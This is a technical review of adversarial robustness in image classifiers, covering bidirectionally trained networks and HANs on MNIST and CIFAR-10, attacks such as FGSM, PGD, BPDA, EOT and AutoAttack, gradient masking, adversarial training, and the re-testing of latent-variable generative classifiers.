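On CIFAR-10, the best HAN result raised accuracy on attacked images from 17.33% to 33.66%, but clean accuracy fell from 71.34% to 54.19%. The ordinary network with four fully connected layers, which had no generative training, did better under the same attack, at 35.10%, though it is a much weaker classifier on clean images. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki judged from sample images that the generator in the fully bidirectional HAN had recovered the distribution of CIFAR-10. If they were right, learning to generate did not make the classifier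 robust, because the fully bidirectional networks had an FGSM accuracy of only 24.45% with biases and 19.81% without.

Under the half-and-half schedule, the linear MNIST network lost almost all of its gain during the ordinary second half of training, and its FGSM accuracy ended at 4.50%. The MNIST HAN kept its gain, which was even slightly larger than with bidirectional learning throughout. One possible reason is that a convolutional network fits nearly all the MNIST training images, so the later ordinary training has little error left to correct and changes the weights less than in a linear network, which keeps making errors.

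### Accuracy on noisy images

In the published tables, both forms of bidirectional training gave lower accuracy on noisy images than ordinary training did in seven of the eight networks. The exception is the CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, where accuracy on noisy images rose from 41.37% to 43.34% with half-and-half training and to 42.83% with bidirectional learning throughout. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by most of the same amount. Yet according to the abstract, and to that of the 2019 conference version by Pontes-Filho and Liwicki, both methods improve robustness to white noise as well as to adversarial examples.

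The drop from clean to noisy accuracy might be a fairer comparison, since bidirectional training often lowers both. Most networks got worse on this measure too. The drop shrank in only three of the sixteen bidirectionally trained cases, all on CIFAR-10, and by at most 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images.

The worst case is the linear MNIST network after half-and-half training. It classified 92.65% of clean images correctly but only 32.16% of noisy ones, compared with 71.38% for the ordinary network. The strongly negative border weights that Pontes-Filho and Liwicki noticed in this network may be responsible. Noise brightens the border, so these weights affect the scores, and they shift the scores by different amounts if they differ between classes. Consistent with this explanation, Pontes-Filho and Liwicki suggest that weight decay could improve accuracy on noisy images by shrinking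 the weights on inputs that never change, but they did not test weight decay.

The noise results are also hard to compare with the FGSM results because Pontes-Filho and Liwicki do not specify the distribution of the noise or what 10% means. If each pixel changes by up to 0.1, the noise is a third as large as the attack on MNIST but more than three times as large as the attack on CIFAR-10. The figure could also mean a blend of 90% image and 10% noise, or noise in a tenth of the pixels.

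### The response to pure noise

The other noise test gave the networks images that contained nothing but noise. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki measured the response in two ways, once with the output scores passed through a sigmoid and once with a softmax:

r_sigmoid = max C_sigmoid(x_noise) / max C_sigmoid(x_test)

r_softmax = max C_softmax(x_noise) / max C_softmax(x_test)

Here C is the classifier, x_noise the noise images and x_test the real test images. The sigmoid treats each class separately, so all ten outputs can be near zero at once, and the ideal rate is 0. The ten softmax outputs must add up to 1, so the largest can't be below 0.1, which is the ideal rate for the softmax.

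The maximum is taken over classes and apparently also over all the images in the set. If so, a softmax rate of 1 means that at least one noise image received as much confidence as the most confidently classified real image, but the rate doesn't show how many did. A single real image that produces a very strong response can also make the denominator large, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that typical real images produce a stronger response than noise.

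The MNIST network with 16 hidden units improved most clearly. Ordinary training gave a sigmoid rate of 0.9983 and a softmax rate of 0.984. Bidirectional training lowered these to 0.5 and 0.1. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, and ten equal scores give each class a probability of 0.1, so every score must have been essentially zero for every noise image. In a network without biases, this happens when all the hidden units are off, assuming they output zero for negative inputs.

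Switching off all the hidden units is a sensible response to noise, but it may simply be due to the noise's brightness. An MNIST image is mostly black. If the noise was spread evenly between black and white, its images were much brighter than any digit, and negative weights on the normally black pixels would have been enough to switch the hidden units off. Noise as dark as a typical digit would be a harder test. The same network reached only 8.14% under FGSM, so a network can reject pure noise almost perfectly and still have almost no resistance to attack.

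In the linear MNIST network, the sigmoid rate was about 3 × 10⁻¹² after ordinary training, but the softmax rate was 1. The sigmoid rate implies that the highest score any noise image received was about −26. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if one class scores −26 and the others score −60, it assigns the first class a probability of almost exactly 1. Bidirectional training lowered the sigmoid rate to 0 and left the softmax rate at 1. In the linear CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the sigmoid rate from 0.9999 to 0, but the softmax rate stayed above 0.97.

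A low sigmoid rate could still be useful if the system rejected any input for which all the sigmoid outputs were small. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki did not build or test such a rule, and the classifier they evaluated always chooses a digit or an object. Testing the rule would also have required counting how many real images it rejects.

The MNIST HAN, the most robust network under FGSM, showed no improvement on either measure. Its sigmoid and softmax rates were both 1 under all three training schedules, with and without biases, so it does not meet the original aim of a classifier whose outputs become active only for real images. On CIFAR-10, only the HAN trained bidirectionally throughout, without biases, had lower rates, at 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ for sigmoid and 0.90 for softmax. It was also the least accurate HAN on clean images, at 42.64%.

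### Which results were published

Pontes-Filho and Liwicki seem to have trained every version on both datasets, which would make 28 combinations of architecture, biases and dataset. Their tables cover the eight that they describe as the most significant results. For bidirectional propagation of errors, they chose the two linear networks for the largest relative improvement under FGSM, the network with 16 hidden units for its response to pure noise, and the CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers for its improvement in clean accuracy. They also mention that clean accuracy improved in a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers, but they don't give the numbers.

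The tables leave out the convolutional network trained with bidirectional propagation of errors, every version of that method with biases, and the fully connected HAN. The selection rule does limit what some of the missing results could be. FGSM accuracy in the linear CIFAR-10 network rose by 46%, the largest relative improvement for that method and dataset, so every unpublished CIFAR-10 network trained with that method must have gained less. The limit on MNIST is a factor of 14, which rules out very little.

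Each row also comes from the training iteration with the best accuracy on the test set. Choosing the network this way slightly inflates the clean accuracies. It also makes the half-and-half results harder to interpret, since the chosen iteration could in principle come from either half of training. Using a separate validation set and reporting the accuracies at the end of training would have avoided both problems.

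The tables show no repeated runs. Training results can vary with the random starting weights, especially for GANs, so small differences in these tables mean little. For example, the two best MNIST HANs, at 95.92% and 95.66%, differ by 26 images. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 96%, particularly as the rise appears in all four bidirectionally trained versions.

The design does not allow a fair comparison between the two methods either, because the HAN used the InfoGAN architecture and bidirectional propagation of errors did not. Ordinary training on that architecture gave only about 5% under FGSM, so the architecture alone does not explain the HAN's result. But nobody knows what bidirectional propagation of errors would have achieved on the same network, or whether the HAN needed the GAN part of its training.

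### Biases, batch normalisation and equal neurons

Pontes-Filho and Liwicki attribute part of the robustness to all neurons having the same likelihood of activation. They removed the biases because a bias makes a neuron easier or harder to activate whatever its input. They credit batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs to keep them close to zero, with a similar balancing effect.

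Only the part about biases can be checked against the tables, and only for the HAN. Without biases, FGSM accuracy was higher in five of six comparisons, with the largest gain, 7.9 points, for half-and-half training on CIFAR-10. The exception was bidirectional learning throughout on CIFAR-10, where the version without biases scored 4.6 points lower under FGSM and 13.9 points lower on clean images. With one run per version, this is weak evidence that removing biases helps. Their removal is certainly not the main cause of the MNIST result, because the HAN with biases also reached 93.75%.

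Batch normalisation complicates even this comparison. At test time it subtracts a stored average from each neuron's input, which has the same effect as adding a bias. The HAN "without bias" therefore probably kept something equivalent to biases in its normalised layers. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki list no HAN without batch normalisation in their tables, so the role of batch normalisation itself is untested. They also did not measure how often individual neurons were active, so the idea of equal importance remains a conjecture.

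They also infer that biological neural networks work by matching contrasts in several layers. They liken this to Haar-like features, simple filters from an older object detection method that compare the brightness of neighbouring areas. The inference rests on the weights of networks without hidden layers, where templates are easy to see. The results with 16 hidden units give little reason to extend it to deeper networks.

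### Reception

In a 2018 survey, Serban and colleagues accepted that bidirectional learning made the weights more robust and adversarial examples harder to generate, but wrote that "the results fail to scale to larger datasets". They presumably meant CIFAR-10, the only other dataset in the study, although it has larger images, not more images. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki themselves concluded that the differences between the two datasets, and between architectures, needed investigation.

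The survey's catalogue of defences also lists bidirectional networks as defeated and as lacking a threat model. The entry doesn't cite an attack that defeated them, and the catalogue lists most of its defences as defeated.

A later version of the survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020), drops the remark about scaling and rates the method instead. On a three-grade scale, Serban gives bidirectional networks the lowest grade for strength, experimental set-up and research impact (measured by citations per month), and the middle grade for complexity. The lowest grade for strength is meant for broken defences, but the survey's discussion of broken defences does not mention this one. Serban writes in the conclusion that all defences up to that point had been broken, which may explain the grade.

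No known study has independently replicated the 2018 experiments or tried a stronger attack on these networks, even though Pontes-Filho and Liwicki published their code. The reported 95.92% is therefore only an upper bound on the HAN's accuracy under the worst attack at ε = 0.3, and the true value could be far lower.

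## How stronger attacks test a defence

The best MNIST HAN kept 95.92% accuracy under FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had reported almost the same figure, 95.6%, for an adversarially trained network at the same ε of 0.3. Stronger attacks lowered that network's accuracy to 89.3%. Such attacks might also lower the HAN's accuracy by a few points, or they might reduce it to zero.

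FGSM's single step works well if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. If the loss surface is curved, following the first gradient may produce an image that the network still classifies correctly, and training can create such a surface by accident. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no resistance to an attack with several steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images at ε = 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack. At ε = 2/255, the same kind of training gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, probably because the loss is closer to linear over such a short distance.

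### One step in the wrong direction

FGSM can fail even on a linear classifier, whose scores have no curvature. One example is a classifier with two inputs, three classes and no biases. Its weights are (0, 0) for the true class, (2, −1) for class A and (−1, 2) for class B. The input is (−2.5, −2.5), and the attack may change each value by up to ε = 1, with no other limit on the values.

| Input | True class | Class A | Class B |
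|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (−2.5, −2.5) | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| After FGSM, (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| After a step towards A, (−1.5, −3.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

At the original input, A and B are equally probable, so the gradient of the loss points along (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 1). FGSM therefore raises both inputs by 1. Raising the first input increases A's score but lowers B's, and raising the second does the opposite, so each score rises by only 1 and the label does not change. An attacker who targets A alone raises the first input and lowers the second, which raises A's score by 3 and changes the label. FGSM would need an ε above 2.5 to change this label, while the targeted step needs only a little over 0.83.

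The targeted step is also the best possible attack towards A, because each input contributes to the difference between two scores independently of the others. In any linear classifier, the attacker can move class k ahead relative to the true class y by at most ε‖w_y − wₖ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. With biases b, the label therefore survives every allowed change exactly when

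(w_y − wₖ) · x + b_y − bₖ > ε‖w_y − wₖ‖₁ for every wrong class k.

In the example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 3, so the condition fails. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the attacker moves each pixel as far as both limits allow and compares the two scores for the resulting image.

For the 2018 MNIST network with no hidden layer, checking the whole test set takes about 71 million multiplications, a second or less on a laptop. Anyone who retrained the linear networks from the published code could therefore calculate their robustness exactly. This calculation does not work for networks with nonlinear hidden units, where a pixel's effect on the scores depends on the other pixels, so an attacker has to search for adversarial examples.

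### Many steps, many starting points

Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects FGSM's reliance on a single gradient. It takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps with α = 0.01. Their CIFAR-10 network, attacked at ε = 8/255, had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

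More steps alone would not help in the three-class example. If PGD starts at the original input, A and B remain equally probable at every step, so the attack ends at (−1.5, −1.5), as FGSM does. The loss there is 0.37, a local maximum because no small allowed move increases it, but the loss at (−1.5, −3.5) is 0.98.

Random restarts correct this failure. The attacker runs PGD several times from random points within the bound, and an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails. In the example, if one input exceeds the other by more than (ln 2)/3 (about 0.23) at the start, one wrong class dominates the gradient and PGD reaches the adversarial corner. About 78% of random starts meet this condition, so five starts all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%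 with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps.

They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses were all close together, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they examined, but the example shows that it can't hold for every classifier, and it applies only to the loss that PGD is set to increase.

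### Choosing the loss

A larger loss does not always mean a better attack. Suppose a perturbed image gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and two wrong classes 0.3 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92, and the predicted label is still correct. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the label is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend a consistent loss, where higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations used an inconsistent loss, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed a successful attack.

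One consistent choice is the highest wrong score minus the true score, which is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. A targeted loss instead uses the score of one chosen wrong class, and the attacker repeats the attack for each wrong class. On ten-class datasets this takes nine times as long, but it removes the conflict between A and B in the example. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a targeted attack with 40 steps was only slightly stronger, leaving 92.7% accuracy compared with 93.2% for the untargeted one.

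Losses based on scores also avoid a numerical failure. If the true class's score exceeds all others by more than about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes are too small for 32-bit arithmetic and round to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy. A network could gain this kind of "robustness" by multiplying its last layer's weights by a large number, without changing any predicted label.

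### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. The saturated softmax is one example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways the design of a defence can cause gradient masking and gives an attack for each.

Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD moves. Yet a pixel at 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, rounds to 0.4 if the attacker raises it by 8/255. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding to compute the scores but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing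 step g returns roughly its input, the simplest substitute is to treat g as if it changed nothing, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the substitution should affect only the backward pass. Also using the smooth version to compute the scores made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

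Other defences are random. They might shift the image by a few pixels in a direction that they draw afresh each time. An attack that uses one draw per gradient overfits to that draw and fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇ₓ E[ J(θ, t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

The third group runs an optimisation loop before classifying, for example to find the generator output closest to the image. Differentiating through hundreds of steps can give gradients that vanish or explode. The attacker can instead search for an adversarial example among images that the loop leaves unchanged. If a differentiable function h(z) produces only such images, the attacker can optimise z and skip the loop.

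An attacker who has no usable gradient can use attacks that don't need one. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for a different network and tries them on the target. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that increases the loss, so it needs only the target's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying such methods when the loss is hard to differentiate. One defence they examined was designed to make the loss hard to differentiate by keeping only the k largest activations in each layer. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points.

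Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all described as withstanding white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The seven included the two early purifiers that use generative models. The attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% on CIFAR-10 and that of Defense-GAN, the partial case, to 55% on MNIST. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, close to the original figure.

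### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack rather than credit the defence:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack without any bound fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
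- A larger ε does not lead to more errors.

They add that the signs may not reveal every case. The networks of Mądry and colleagues pass the first two tests, because their accuracy falls steadily from FGSM to longer PGD attacks, and adversarial images made on a separately trained copy reduce it less than direct attacks do.

The only attack in the 2018 tables of Pontes-Filho and Liwicki is FGSM at one ε per dataset, so most of these signs can't be checked there. But the tables also give accuracy under white noise, which looks suspiciously low for one network. The MNIST HAN trained bidirectionally throughout, without biases, had 95.66% accuracy under FGSM and only 94.91% with 10% white noise. So on at least 75 test images, a single random draw of noise caused an error and FGSM did not. The noise distribution is unknown, but if the noise stayed within 0.3 per pixel, FGSM missed adversarial examples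 for these images, which is the fourth sign. Either way, a network that is less accurate under noise than under FGSM needs to be tested with a better attack before anyone can call it robust.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

An evaluator using PGD must choose the step size, loss and number of restarts, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises a difference between scores divided by the spread of the top scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

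AutoAttack can lower accuracy much more than PGD does. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also takes a lot of compute, so some evaluations use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's attacks on a fixed quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses the full test.

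RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that it does so because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences and evaluating them properly takes more care. This rule excludes most purifiers, but it would not exclude bidirectionally trained networks, which classify with an ordinary forward pass.

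Even a good set of standard attacks cannot replace an attack designed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. Nearly all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but these were often attacks that had broken an earlier defence and had not been adapted to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced, usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

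### What adversarial training achieves

The networks of Mądry and colleagues became the standard of comparison for later defences. Their training follows the min-max formulation, with PGD from a random start as the inner attack. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3 | 45.8 |
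| Strongest PGD attack made on a separately trained copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

The same MNIST architecture had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, even though ordinary training worked for them. This is relevant to the 2018 experiments because a small network may lack the capacity for a robust decision boundary, whatever its training objective.

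Results have since improved a great deal. The CIFAR-10 record in Bunzel's July 2026 review is 75.28% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, where the usual bound is only 4/255, the best entry has 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images. Both entries use the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the features of an adversarially trained network after training. The newest models in the review date from 2024, but later work has not clearly overtaken them on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97%, about 31 test images fewer than the record, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet with smaller models.

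Generative models contribute to these results mainly by supplying training images. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model. In a shorter series of runs, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.85% with real images only to 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated. With this approach, the classifier itself does not learn to generate images.

Huang and colleagues tested something closer to the bidirectional idea by training classifiers adversarially while pushing their internal features to resemble those of a frozen diffusion model. This raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%, and that of a convolutional network on ImageNet from 54.34% to 56.42%. To check whether the benefit came only from the diffusion model's exposure to noisy images, they replaced it with a network trained to classify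 noisy images. In this smaller CIFAR-10 setting, accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of adversarial training alone. Learning to generate therefore seems to produce useful features, but the gain over adversarial training is one or two points. Without adversarial training, a simple classifier on the diffusion features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive at the usual perturbation bounds.

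### Tests for a bidirectionally trained network

The exact calculation is enough for the networks with no hidden layer. The others need a series of attacks at the original ε, starting with the 100 steps and 20 restarts that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. The evaluator should run PGD with cross-entropy and then with a targeted score difference for each of the nine wrong classes. The evaluator should also run the same attacks on the ordinary networks of the same architecture, and train each kind of network several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

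The next test should be AutoAttack. EOT and BPDA are unnecessary if the forward pass is deterministic and differentiable. The HAN's batch normalisation must use its stored averages during the attack. In training mode, an image's predicted label depends on the other images in the batch, so the attack targets a different classifier from the one in use.

Transfer attacks would help reveal masked gradients. The evaluator could make adversarial examples on the ordinarily trained control network and on a second HAN with different starting weights, then test them on the original HAN. If either set caused more errors than direct PGD, the original HAN's gradients would be misleading. The evaluator could also draw 100,000 random points within the bound around images on which PGD fails, to check whether PGD is missing adversarial examples, as the noise results suggest it may be.

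An adaptive attack could target the features that bidirectional training is supposed to improve. Tramèr and colleagues describe one method, in which the attacker picks a real image of another class and perturbs the original until its activations at an inner layer match those of the chosen image. If a HAN's hidden units respond only to realistic digit shapes, such a match should be difficult to achieve within ε = 0.3. Showing that bidirectional learning improves on adversarial training would require a comparison with adversarial training alone, because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added something to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

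The evaluator should also increase ε until the classifier cannot succeed. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives this grey image a single label, so it can classify at most one class correctly, or 10% of the images on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero for a network that uses more than one label. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. If a HAN kept any accuracy under PGD at ε = 1, the attack would be failing, and the accuracy measured at ε = 0.3 could not count as evidence of robustness.

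## Latent-variable generative classifiers and their re-testing

A classifier that applies Bayes' rule needs more computation at test time than the networks of Pontes-Filho and Liwicki, because it must estimate how probable the image is under each label. In 2018, two groups built such classifiers from variational autoencoders, and both reported that their classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues later broke one of the designs.

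### Scoring a label

Estimating p(x|y) is hard because the pixels of an image depend on one another. Naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier, treats them as independent once the label is known, which is clearly wrong for a pen stroke. Li and colleagues' "deep Bayes" classifiers add a latent variable z, a vector of hidden numbers that can encode properties affecting many pixels at once, such as the slant of a digit.

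A variational autoencoder has two networks. The decoder turns a latent variable z into an image, and the encoder takes an image and estimates which values of z could have produced it. In deep Bayes the encoder also receives a label, so its estimate for an image labelled 7 can differ from its estimate for the same image labelled 1. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training images and their labels.

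To score label y for an image x, the classifier draws K latent vectors z₁, …, z_K from the encoder's distribution q(z|x, y) and computes

log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y) ]

Most values of z produce images that look nothing like x and add almost nothing to the total, so the classifier uses importance sampling. It draws z from the encoder's distribution q, which is concentrated on values likely to produce a match, and divides by q to correct for the uneven sampling. Li and colleagues used K = 10 draws. A softmax over all the label scores then gives the class probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same image can get different labels on different runs.

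### Seven ways to connect image, label and latent variable

The product p(x, z, y) can be split up in several ways, and Li and colleagues compared seven:

| Model | p(x, z, y) |
|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z, x) |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z, x) |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) |

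The first letter of each model's name means generative or discriminative. A middle F means that the image and label are connected both directly and through z, while a B means that they are connected only through z, which acts as a bottleneck. The last letter is the variable the model starts from. In DFX and DBX, p(x) is the same for every label and cancels, so the plausibility of the image does not affect the predicted label. DFZ does model the image, but it predicts the label with a network that takes the image as a direct input.

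GBZ is the model that matters most in what follows. Apart from the averaging over draws, its score for a label has four parts:

log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y)

The first part is high if the decoder reproduces the image well. The second is high if another small network predicts the label y from z alone. The last two compare how likely z is overall with how likely it is under the encoder.

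### Results on digits and on airplanes against frogs

Li and colleagues wanted to test natural images as well as MNIST, but their fully generative models were too inaccurate on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, where GFZ and GFY both had clean accuracies below 50%. They therefore used only the airplane and frog images, a two-class task they called CIFAR-binary. On this task, the four generative models had clean accuracies of 89% to 92%, compared with 95% to 96% for the three discriminative ones. The accuracies under attack do not reflect this difference, because the attacks used only the 1,577 test images (of 2,000) that every model had classified correctly.

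The table gives accuracy in per cent under FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of PGD that carries part of each step into the next. PGD and MIM took 40 steps of size 0.01. The last row gives results for a Bayesian neural network, an ordinary classifier that switches off random units at test time as well as in training.

| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3: FGSM | PGD | MIM | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.05: PGD | MIM |
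|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 38.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| GFY | 46.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| GBZ | 62.0 | 32.5 | 5.6 | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| GBY | 47.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 67.3 | 56.5 |
| DFZ | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DFX | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DBX | 58.1 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Bayesian network | 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

On CIFAR-binary, the generative models are much more robust than the discriminative ones under both multi-step attacks. On MNIST, the ranking depends on the attack. GBZ seems by far the most robust under PGD, but its accuracy drops from 32.5% to 5.6% under MIM, where the most accurate model is DBX, a discriminative model. None of these figures comes near the 89.3% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at the same ε. Li and colleagues compared their models only with classifiers that had no adversarial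 training.

They also ran the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label instead of working within a fixed bound. Many of the digits that fooled the generative models were ambiguous to people too, such as a 4 that had become close to a 9. A classifier that had learned the shapes of digits should fail this way, but a weak attack can produce the same result by missing smaller perturbations.

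### Structure and bottlenecks

Li and colleagues concluded that a model's structure strongly affects its robustness and that a bottleneck helps against L-infinity attacks. The clearest support comes from the discriminative DBX on MNIST, whose accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 fell from 36.6% to 3.0% when they widened z from 16 to 128 dimensions. A narrow z presumably retains fewer small image details that an attacker could use. GBY showed a weaker trend, falling from 49.7% to 35.1%, and GBZ showed no clear trend, with 62.8% at the narrowest setting and 57.5% at the widest.

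It is harder to tell which generative structure is most robust. On CIFAR-binary, GBZ did best under both PGD and MIM, but on MNIST at ε = 0.3 it beat GFZ only under PGD. MIM adds momentum to the attack, so the PGD ranking on MNIST may reflect how hard each model is to attack with PGD rather than how many adversarial examples it has.

### A generative model on discriminative features

To handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained their generative classifiers on features from an inner layer of VGG16 instead of on pixels. VGG16 is an ordinary convolutional network and had a clean accuracy of 93.59%; the generative classifiers stayed near 90%. Under PGD at ε = 0.02 (about 5/255), VGG16's accuracy fell to 0.6%, while GBZ kept 38.3% with features from the ninth convolutional layer but only 6.1% with features from a later, fully connected layer.

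Their explanation is that distances between such features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. They added that an attacker with access to the whole system might still find a small perturbation that moves the features close to those of a wrong class.

### The check for gradient masking

Li and colleagues checked for masked gradients by testing whether two kinds of attack that do not use the classifier's gradients were more effective than PGD.

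One was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores. It changes the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two scores, and averages many such comparisons. Li and colleagues ran 100 iterations with 2,000 samples each. These are the accuracies that remained, in per cent, with the MNIST figures measured on 1,000 random test images:

| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3: PGD | SPSA | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.05: PGD | SPSA |
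|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 96.4 |
| GBZ | 29.7 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| GBY | 7.4 | 71.0 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| GFY | 2.3 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 96.3 |

In the other test, a transfer attack, the attacker trained an ordinary convolutional network to imitate the generative classifier, then used adversarial examples made for the imitation against the original. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, GBZ kept 55.3% accuracy when the attacker had the training data and the classifier's probabilities for it, and 70.7% when the attacker could only ask for labels.

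PGD with the true gradients did more damage in every case, and Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. They did not claim that their models would withstand all possible attacks.

### The re-test

Tramèr and colleagues attacked GBZ with its published code and trained weights. More PGD steps and more latent draws did not help at first. They then tried random perturbations with many restarts, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand trials.

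The perturbations had little to do with it. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unmodified test image several times in a row, the classifier mislabelled it with a probability of 5% to 10%, because ten latent draws give only a rough estimate of the scores. An attacker could simply resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance. More draws would reduce these errors but make every classification slower. (The rate is also higher than the average error of about 2.5% that Li and colleagues measured for GBZ on MNIST, and the re-test does not account for the difference.)

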